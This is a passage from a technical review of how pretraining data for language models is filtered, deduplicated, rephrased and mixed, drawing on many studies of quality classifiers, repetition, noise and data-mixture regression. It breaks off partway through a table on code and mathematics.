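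| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

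The instructions came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection written mostly by language models, and the explanations came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. Few people would call a Reddit forum better written than Wikipedia, so these examples may have worked better because they consist of questions with answers, as benchmarks do.

More elaborate methods did worse than fastText filtering. In a separate test on smaller models, fastText filtering gave an average score of 30.2, compared with 27.5 without a classifier. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. Keeping the pages most likely to have links from other pages gave 26.1, which was lower than using no classifier. The team could not fully measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. Their final model, with 7 billion parameters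 and 2.6 trillion tokens of training text, scored 63.7% on MMLU. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on almost six times as much text, scored 66.2%.

FineWeb-Edu uses grades instead of positive examples. Penedo and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a model with about 110 million parameters to predict the grades and used it to grade the corpus. Raising the minimum score improves quality but leaves less text. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, and a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

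Nvidia later compared these corpora by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of each. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports the average scores on ten tests as 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 for DCLM and 60.1 for the best part of Nvidia's own corpus, Nemotron-CC. Su, Kong and colleagues objected in *Nemotron-CC* that the two older corpora throw away 90% of the data, which leaves too little for long training runs. They combined several classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules, and had a language model rephrase some of the text.

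*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small Chinese model, explicitly defines text quality by benchmark performance. It assumes that text which improves a model in training will also make good positive examples for a classifier, and chooses the examples on that basis.

### What the scores measure

An educational score may partly reflect style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia showed larger increases. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or less to one high enough to pass. Clearer writing may make a page more useful for training, so some of the increase could be justified. Even so, someone who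 wants weak or misleading material in a training corpus can improve its chances by rewriting it in this style.

Some of the problem comes from the grades. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model, the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The pages weren't typical, however, because the researchers had picked ones whose scores changed a lot after rewriting.

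Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) question whether classifiers select text that resembles their positive examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), they trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with varying strictness by classifiers, using several collections of positive examples. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If it had also made the text more like the positive examples, the models should have become better at predicting those examples. At first they usually did, but as filtering became stricter still, their loss on the examples rose again. With two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered text had a higher loss than models trained on unfiltered text.

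The reason is in how the classifier calculates its score. With ideal training, the score of a page is

score = *p*(good) ÷ [*p*(good) + *p*(web)]

where *p*(good) is how common that kind of page is among the positive examples and *p*(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose news commentary makes up 30% of the positive examples and 20% of the web, while step-by-step explanations make up 10% of the examples and 1% of the web. Commentary scores 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, and explanations score 0.10 ÷ 0.11 = 0.91. A strict threshold keeps only the explanations, and the model then learns nothing from commentary, although commentary is three times as common among the examples.

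Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one collection of positive examples into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the highest-scoring group but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. The highest-scoring examples were also the most similar to the benchmark questions. A different method, which picks web pages so that their overall mix matches the positive examples, did improve prediction of those examples. But when the examples were a general collection of instructions with answers, this method led to lower benchmark scores than the classifier did.

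The researchers also report that filtered text can be better for training than the positive examples used to train the filter. They used one classifier to select the top 20% of a web corpus, then used that selection as the positive examples for a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1% according to the second classifier answered 53.8% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the positive examples. But those examples were also filtered web text, so this doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than, say, an equal amount of text from carefully edited books.

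Finally, they tested whether a higher classifier score means cleaner text in general. They made dirty corpora by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on a cleaner version usually predicted the dirty text better than models trained on the dirty text itself, presumably because clean text is easier to learn from. Models trained on higher-scoring text had no such advantage in predicting lower-scoring text. The score therefore seems to reflect subject and style more than general quality.

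The benchmark gains are still real, but the study undermines the usual explanation for them, that the filter finds more text like a trusted collection. It instead attributes most of the benefit to removing bad pages. The evidence comes mainly from small models and one easy benchmark, but the formula for the score applies to any well-trained classifier of this type. A developer who wants good predictions across many kinds of text therefore can't rely on benchmark scores alone to choose a filter.

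### Filtering with written instructions

All these pipelines have to process billions of pages, so they use programs that need little compute. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) introduced a method that replaces both the extraction program and the filters with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a plain-language description of useful training data, and either produces clean training text from the page or discards the page. For the page about the Moon, it could keep the explanation and its table and leave out the advertisements, without a separate rule for each.

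From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. The first figure is so large partly because DCLM deliberately keeps only the top tenth of its pages. A looser filter would also produce more text, but we would normally expect that text to be worse. Liang found that models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters all did better with the new text than with either of the older corpora. Their loss, measured in bits per byte (the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes), was up to 12.9% lower on two sets of evaluations.

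Running a large model on every page of the web would take a great deal of compute, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. A cascade saves compute because the models that need the least can remove many pages before the others run. The cascade's decision to keep or discard a page matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. That may be less accurate than it sounds, because if the large model discards most pages, a program that discarded everything would also match it most of the time. A 94.6% match rate would also mean more than 100 million different decisions in an archive of 2.16 billion pages.

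The imitation nevertheless gave better results than the original, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger models. One possible reason is that a cascade that takes little compute can process many more pages, which gives the developer more distinct text to train on. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it.

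*ReScraper* (September 2026) describes a similar method that uses one small language model. The model receives all the visible text of a page, with numbered lines. It first marks the lines to remove, such as menus and footers, and then keeps, edits or rewrites the remaining text, or deletes the page. When a page needs only a few lines removed, the model can write their numbers instead of reproducing the whole text.

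### How much progress came from better data?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better corpora from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public corpus and a published model recipe, including the network design and training settings. They then trained models by pairing recipes with corpora from different years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the later ones included UltraFineWeb, a much larger corpus filtered with a classifier. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of by loss.

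With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the corpora of 2025 made training 12.0 times as efficient as those of 2019, so a model needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new corpus helped old recipes about as much as new ones. The sum of a fixed effect for the corpus and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores.

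These runs were tiny. Chinchilla's training took about 59,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han point out that much research on models has aimed to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and small runs can't show its value. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. The benchmarks were relatively easy and mostly multiple-choice, and the scores were noisy. The choice of benchmarks probably also favours data, because the developers of corpora such as FineWeb chose their filters using similar tests.

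Nvidia's comparison of three corpora provides some evidence from larger runs. Each of its models used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the largest in Patel and Han's experiment, and the models trained on the best and worst corpora still scored 7 points apart. *Physics of Language Models* reports that the change in network design it studies raised scores on the same tests by less than this, although that change is only one of many made to models since 2019.

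## Does filtering still help when computing power is plentiful?

A strict filter has little downside as long as enough text passes it to fill the training run. Most comparisons of filters, including those behind FineWeb and DCLM, test this situation. Every model trains on the same number of tokens, so a better page replaces each discarded one. With enough computing power, a developer runs out of filtered text and has to repeat it or bring back some of what the filter removed.

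In an early study, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that filtering web text very aggressively made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. Gao suspected that a filter's score only approximates quality, and that selecting too strictly for high scores harms quality itself. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested not filtering at all.

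### Training on everything

They started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and drew random samples, or pools, of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They then applied five filters to the smallest pool:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
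| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and similar ones) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on each set of text in separate runs of different lengths, repeating the text as often as necessary, and looked for the lowest loss the text could give, however much computing power it took. They measured the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of model-written texts. The first two are filtered web text, so they should favour models trained on filtered text.

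Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the four larger filtered sets. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered pool, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss, 3.37 nats. Scores on three benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier.

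The DCLM filter was at an obvious disadvantage with only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a large model. But when Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million, the unfiltered pool still produced better results. Their training settings may also have put filtered text at a disadvantage. They tried weight decay of 0.1 to 0.5, while Kim and colleagues needed 3.2 for their largest models on repeated text. They also used batches of 512 sequences, while Min got much better results from repeated text with 64. Smaller sets need more repetition, so better settings would probably have helped them more.

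### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the smallest pool. One was made-up words, such as "hqovl" and "bwdws", in random order. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

Random strings and shuffled pages both clearly harmed the smallest model. In larger models, the harm from random strings shrank towards zero, and a small amount of them helped slightly, perhaps by making it harder to memorise the pool. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them in every mixture except the most extreme one, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". These pages were also new to the model, so they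 added information that repeating the original pool could not.

### Irrelevant text and wrong text

A model can learn from data that contains junk without harm if the context shows which parts are junk. After a few made-up words, it can predict more of them without changing its predictions for ordinary English. Mohri and colleagues use a very simple model to show how model size could matter here. It multiplies its input by a table of numbers called a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent input-to-output patterns it can hold.

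Suppose there are two tasks, one useful and one junk, with equally strong patterns and inputs that never overlap. One example in ten comes from the useful task. A matrix of rank 1 can hold only one pattern. Its average error is lowest if it holds the junk pattern, which covers nine examples in ten, so it learns nothing about the useful task. A matrix of rank 2 holds both patterns, so the junk does no harm. A proof extends this result to any number of tasks. The avoidable error comes from the weakest patterns, which don't fit, and vanishes once the rank is high enough to hold them all. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model far simpler than a transformer.

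One of their measurements supports the idea that context separates the two. A model trained with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text predicted ordinary text better, averaged over whole pages, than a model trained without shuffled text. It lost this advantage on the first token, because nothing at that point shows whether the page is shuffled.

False statements are different. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" has the same context as the true sentence, so the model can't keep the two apart. Since the loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, a larger model will only reproduce the share of errors more faithfully. Filtering can then help, provided the filter removes wrong continuations at a higher rate than right ones. For a simplified model that predicts by counting similar training examples, the researchers derive

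reduction in loss = −ln[*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w* ÷ *r*]

where *p* is the share of right continuations before filtering, *w* is the fraction of wrong ones the filter keeps, and *r* is the fraction of right ones it keeps. Suppose *p* is 0.9. A filter that keeps 20% of the right continuations and 10% of the wrong ones raises the share of right ones to 94.7% and lowers the loss by 0.05 nats. A very strict filter that happens to keep 2% of the right ones and 4% of the wrong ones lowers the share to 81.8% and raises the loss by 0.10.

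To see how much wrong text the web contains, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. The check covered only a few subjects, chosen partly for their rare keywords, so it is weak evidence about subjects where false claims are popular.

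Existing filters can be better at removing the less harmful kind of text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, one pipeline removed most maze pages, which are obvious nonsense, while another let through defective code, which teaches wrong continuations in plausible contexts. The paper also reports one maze page in the released FineWeb corpus, where the language filter had given it a score of 0.985 for English.

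### Noise inside documents

Random noise in training data often does little damage. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text with random tokens added. When 20% of the data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Their explanation for the small increase also depends on noise and clean text having separate contexts.

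Noise in the middle of a document, such as the identification codes of random letters and digits found on web pages, is harder to separate from the text around it. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into documents and trained each model 20 times. In some runs the loss shot up and stayed high, which never happened with clean text. With 5% of the tokens as noise, this happened in 15% of runs for a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters.

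Training failed more often for larger models than for small ones, mainly because the larger models had more layers. Mohri and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared the losses that successful runs reached, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted failed runs. Zhang and colleagues also used the most disruptive noise they could find, drawn from just five tokens, and left out a common stabilising step called QK normalisation. Their result still means that a large model's capacity doesn't protect it if the noise ruins the training run.

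Noise can also slow training without ruining it. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter model a short warm-up on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences, then trained it on web text in which they had replaced 15% of the sequences with random tokens. It needed 49% fewer tokens of that text to reach the same loss as a model without the warm-up. Smaller models given the warm-up relied less on corrupted tokens when predicting other corrupted tokens. A model without the warm-up seems to waste some of its training on modelling the noise.

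### Could the whole crawl beat its filtered part?

The larger the pool, the more passes a model needs before training on unfiltered text gives better results than training on filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the full 670-million-token pool to do better than when trained on only the RefinedWeb part. It needed about three passes when the pool had 2 billion tokens and about ten when it had 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters reached this point on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

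Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they take from DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes over the text. Both estimates put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP. They cite a figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training runs, so the crossover would take 2,000 times as much compute. It would take ten times as much as the level forecast for 2030 in a projection they cite.

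The two methods give consistent compute estimates but imply very different models. By the 6*ND* rule, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes over the crawl, while four passes implies one with about 174 trillion parameters.

Both lines fit the data almost perfectly, but each is based on at most five points, one per model size. The first method also goes beyond the measurements from the start. At 600 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model would train on more than 500 billion tokens, while its crossover on the largest pool came at about 100 billion. The projection then covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. Over that range, an error of 0.2 in the exponent would change the predicted compute by a factor of 7.5.

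Other conditions would change in scaling up to the full crawl, which contains a much higher share of duplicates than a small random sample. The projection also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. Methods such as Liang's, which recover more usable text from the same pages, would make filtered text harder to beat.

The design of recent large models could shift the crossover in the other direction. Many are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that these models overfit sooner when training text is repeated. At 80 million active parameters, an ordinary model could train on text repeated eight times with little harm, but a mixture of experts began to get worse at four. That makes a small filtered corpus less attractive, although 42 passes over the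 whole crawl would be a problem too. The estimate of 10³⁰ could therefore be much too high or much too low, but it does suggest that the crossover is well beyond current training runs.

### When repeating good text works better

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion for German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, compared with many trillions in English. They started with 496 million web pages and kept only those that three classifiers rated as coherent, informative and educational, which left 28 billion tokens. They then trained models for 100 billion tokens, either on 3.6 passes over the filtered text or on a single pass over a random sample.

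A model with 350 million parameters averaged 39.2 on six benchmarks when trained on the core, compared with 34.4 when trained on the random sample. With 1 billion parameters, the gap was slightly larger, at 5.1 points. For the smaller model, the core kept a clear lead when training continued to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes over the core. Starting with random text and switching to the core halfway didn't beat using the core throughout. But the filter has to be good. Training on another filtered set, which other researchers had made with weaker models, gave a score of only 33.1 after 4.8 passes.

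Experiments on English text with a larger model gave similar results. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. Once they doubled the weight decay, ten passes over DCLM's text gave better benchmark scores than one pass over a RefinedWeb set ten times as large. They expected the result to reverse if text became much scarcer than compute. It did reverse in experiments by Jha and colleagues, where one pass over unfiltered text gave a lower loss than 32 passes over DCLM's text.

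Dividing the amount of distinct filtered text by the size of the model accounts for most of the disagreement:

| Study | Parameters | Distinct filtered tokens | Filtered tokens per parameter | Better training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 1 billion | 28 billion | 28 | Stricter |
| Mohri and colleagues, largest pool | 80 million | 1.3 billion | 16 | Stricter |
| Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion | 25 billion | 2 | Stricter |
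| Mohri and colleagues, largest pool | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 | Looser, after about ten passes |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 million | 50 million | 0.6 | Looser |

Strict filtering produced better models when it left at least two tokens per parameter, and worse models when it left fewer. This is a rough pattern from a few very different experiments, and the length of training also matters. In the fourth row, the stricter text was better until the model had seen the whole pool about ten times, whereas the German models never finished one pass over theirs. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the full crawl, or 31 per parameter for a model with a trillion parameters, which is well above the rough threshold of two.

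The difference in measures is harder to reconcile. The German study used benchmarks, mostly about school subjects and common sense, and one of its classifiers selected educational text, while Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss. Nait Saada and colleagues had found that strict filtering can improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting good text, so some of the advantage the German study found might not show up in the loss. But the advantage did carry over to answering instructions. After the same fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the core answered 24% of prompts correctly, compared with 18% for the one trained on random text.

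Jha and colleagues think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably work better than strict filtering or none. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that web text with middling quality scores can be better for reasoning and coding than the top-rated text, if developers select it by timeliness. Pages that score low on one scale can therefore still be useful, and choosing among them can still help.

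### Continued training on junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* that a tiny amount of junk can do lasting damage to a finished model. They took four models that had already been post-trained and trained them further on Twitter/X posts. The junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and the models were trained on it for three passes, followed by a short round of instruction training.

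For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the damage grew with the share of junk:

| Share of junk | School science questions, with written reasoning | Finding common words in a long text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on posts | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 |

Most of the model's wrong answers on the science questions came from skipping the reasoning, as one might expect after training on short posts. Ten times as much instruction training afterwards helped, but the model still scored 17 points below the original on these questions.

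These results differ from those of Mohri and colleagues' junk tests largely because the junk came at a different stage of training. Mohri and colleagues mixed junk with ordinary text from the beginning, so the model kept learning from both. Xing and colleagues trained on posts alone, at the end. The posts amounted to less than a ten-millionth of Llama 3's original training text, but almost no training followed to correct their effect. The control posts lowered the scores too, which suggests part of the damage came from the switch to a narrow kind of text. With a tenth of the learning rate, the junk did much less harm.

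Mixing in good posts also helped in this study, depending on the kind of junk. In a second experiment, a language model picked out junk posts by their content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims. Training on these alone lowered the science score to 67.7, compared with 76.6 for the control posts. When a fifth of the posts were good, the score was 77.6.

Model size explains less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 5 points when it answered the science questions without written reasoning, but the researchers didn't train it on control posts for comparison. Results for the other models varied widely. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 4.5 points lower when trained on junk posts than on control posts, while a Llama 3 of almost the same size scored 14.9 points lower.

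The distinction between irrelevant and wrong text doesn't explain the effect of popularity either. The gap between junk and control on the science questions was 16.6 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. Popular posts were somewhat angrier and more negative, but the researchers didn't establish whether that caused the difference.

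## How does the mixture of sources affect what is learned?

After filtering, developers decide how much of the training run to give each kind of text. The shares of web pages, code, mathematics, books and different languages make up the data mixture. These shares don't have to match the amounts available, because developers can repeat a small source many times and skip most of a large one.

A training run has a fixed number of tokens, so giving one source a larger share leaves fewer updates from the others. In a small model, sources also compete for parameters, like the two tasks in Mohri and colleagues' rank-1 matrix, which could hold only one pattern. But one source can help a model learn from another. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes a task in which a model follows a chain of relationships from one person to another. The training text contained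 separate facts about the relationships and worked examples that chained them. On questions involving relationships missing from the worked examples, models trained on both kinds of text did better than models trained on either alone in every setting shown.

### From hand-chosen shares to regression

The simplest way to set each source's share of the training data is by judgement. GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia extra weight because they thought it was high-quality text, according to *RegMix* (2024). Some developers still choose shares by hand. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 45% German, 45% English and 10% code.

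Training a full-size model on every promising mixture would take far too much computation, so researchers turned to small proxy models. DoReMi (2023) adjusts each source's share while a proxy trains, to improve the proxy's results on whichever source it handles worst. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), it then averages the shares over several rounds and uses the average for the large model. RegMix instead uses many proxies, each with fixed shares. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts performance from the shares, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the best predicted performance.

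These early methods were not dependable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, found that none of the existing ones consistently beat simply taking the same amount from every source. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, then tested the steps of the regression approach one at a time while developing Olmo 3. Their version predicts a model's loss on each of 52 tasks with the formula

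loss on the task = *c* + e^(*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*p*ₘ)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares of the *m* sources, and the regression finds *c* and the *a*'s. Suppose that for a programming task *a* is −2 for code and 0 for web text. Moving 10 percentage points from web text to code then multiplies the part of the loss above *c* by e^(−0.2), or 0.82.

The method searches for the shares with the lowest average predicted loss. Because the predictions are imperfect, it penalizes shares that are far from the natural ones, which are proportional to the size of each source. It also limits repetition, and the researchers tested a limit of four passes over a source. If code is 5% of the available text and the run is as long as the whole corpus, a 40% share would exceed that limit, because it would mean eight passes over the code.

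In 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the best mixture gave results 12% better than the natural shares did, and it reached the natural shares' final performance in a third of the steps. But the method optimises for a particular list of tasks, so developers can't assume the same gain on other tasks.

### Marin's 200 groups

The Marin project applied this approach to a much larger collection in September 2026. According to Held, the project started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens in total. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens, and filtering out benchmark questions removed far fewer, leaving about 23.1 trillion.

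Marin's programs then assigned every document to one of 40 topics, which came from grouping similar documents automatically. They also scored each document's quality and put it in one of five bands, with separate thresholds for prose, code and mathematics. This gives 40 × 5 = 200 groups, averaging about 116 billion tokens each. The astronomer's page about the Moon would be grouped with pages of similar subject and quality.

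Next, the team trained just over 1,000 small models, each with different weights for the 200 groups, and tested them on benchmarks. They fitted a regression to the results to estimate how well a model trained with any new set of weights would perform, and used it to choose the final weights.

The weights determine how often the model trains on each document. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, a group of 50 billion tokens with a weight of 2% would supply 200 billion, or four passes over the group. A group of 500 billion with a weight of 1% would supply 100 billion, leaving four-fifths of it unused. Weights can therefore partly replace a filter without excluding a whole category. Held argues that relatively low-quality documents are still useful, since much of what a model will encounter is messy.

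A thousand runs is probably enough for 200 groups. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. They recommend at least 3 × (groups + 1) runs, which would be 603 here. But they tested this only with their own formula and at most 24 groups.

### Repeating a small source

The best limit on repetition may be higher than four passes when a scarce source is mixed with a plentiful one. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs on such mixtures, such as 50 million tokens of German with unlimited English. Loss on the scarce source was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over it. The constant supply of new English text seems to act as regularisation, which is missing when the whole corpus repeats.

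Larger models began to overfit after fewer passes but still reached a lower loss. Sedova and colleagues tested models with at most 805 million parameters and measured success only on the scarce source, so the best number of passes for a model's overall ability could be lower.

In one comparison of strict and loose quality filters, a model that used roughly the top tenth of web pages as its scarce source had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text after 30 billion tokens of training. A model that used only the top hundredth had a loss of 2.80 because it had to repeat those pages too often.

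### When small runs mislead

A proxy can be too small to rank mixtures reliably. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked at each size. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for proxies with 30 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million, the size the RegMix paper gives for its proxies. RegMix's public code produces models closer to 15 million, which may explain why its proxies worked. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) adds that tiny proxies tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because they haven't trained for long enough.

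Shorter runs also change how often scarce text repeats. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans to make it 20% of an 8-billion-token run. The model will see the text 16 times. In a trial one-sixteenth as long, the model sees it only once at the same share, so the text seems more useful than it will be in the full run. The developer can restore the 16 passes by using only a sixteenth of the excellent text in the trial.

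Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested this with a 1.17-billion-parameter model, using Wikipedia articles as the scarce source. The estimate of the best Wikipedia share was off by 85 percentage points with an ordinary short trial and by 10 with a trial that matched the repetition. Extrapolating linearly from ordinary trials of two different lengths was about as accurate as matching the repetition, but it used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching the repetition made the prediction from a single trial worse.

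The learning rate can also change which corpus ranks higher. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed their ranking. Each corpus has its own best learning rate. A developer would normally look for it before a full-size run, but comparisons between proxy models usually use one learning rate for every corpus.

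Their solution was to train the proxies with a very low learning rate. With tiny steps, the change in validation loss depends almost entirely on how well the gradients from the training text align with those from the validation text. Larger steps add other effects that depend on the setting. Across 23 corpora, results from 125-million-parameter proxies trained at the low rate had a rank correlation above 0.95 with results from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each corpus.

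Even an accurate prediction for a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. For 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged only 0.59 across the benchmarks.

### Sudden learning above a threshold

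A small proxy can also learn almost nothing from a source that would help a larger model. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed FineWeb-Edu with invented biographies that each gave five facts, such as a person's birth city and employer. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at 40%.

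More training didn't help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost nothing. When the researchers kept the share fixed and made the model larger, accuracy jumped in the same way.

They explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the average loss most. Every biography is equally common, so storing one more always lowers the loss by about the same amount. Each further improvement on web text lowers the loss by less, because the model learns the most useful patterns first.

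Suppose biographies are 10% of the training text and web text is the other 90%. If one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 10, it would lower the average loss by 1. In a small model, the same unit might lower the loss on web text by 5, which lowers the average by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so all the capacity goes to web text. A large model has already learned the common patterns, so another unit might lower its loss on web text by only 0.5, which lowers the average by 0.45. Biographies are then the better use of that unit. Raising the share of biographies can also make them the better use.

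The theory predicts that larger models need a smaller share, and the researchers confirmed this for the biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. The theory also suggests a remedy of discarding some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appears more often and becomes worth storing. In their tests, this increased the total number of biographies the model memorised, as did adding shorter versions of the same facts.

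The thresholds in these experiments are far above the shares that real reference works have in training text. Wikipedia, for example, was less than 0.1% of the text for OLMo 2. But real facts also appear in other sources, unlike the invented facts in the experiments. The results are therefore a better guide to how learning changes with a source's share than to the share a particular source needs for its facts to be learned.

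Fan and colleagues found another sign that competition eases as models grow. At 240 million parameters, mixtures that raised one benchmark score often lowered scores on related benchmarks, but at 1 billion, related scores tended to rise together.

### Does code teach reasoning?

Code typically makes up 10% to 30% of a pretraining corpus, partly because earlier studies found that it improves reasoning in ordinary language. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with a 10-trillion-token corpus. They separated stand-alone programs from pages that mix code with explanations, then removed only the programs and filled the gap with more of everything else. As expected, the models became worse at programming. But they became better at difficult mathematics, so including the programs had lowered those scores:

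| Mathematics test | Effect of including stand-alone code | Effect of more structured mathematics |
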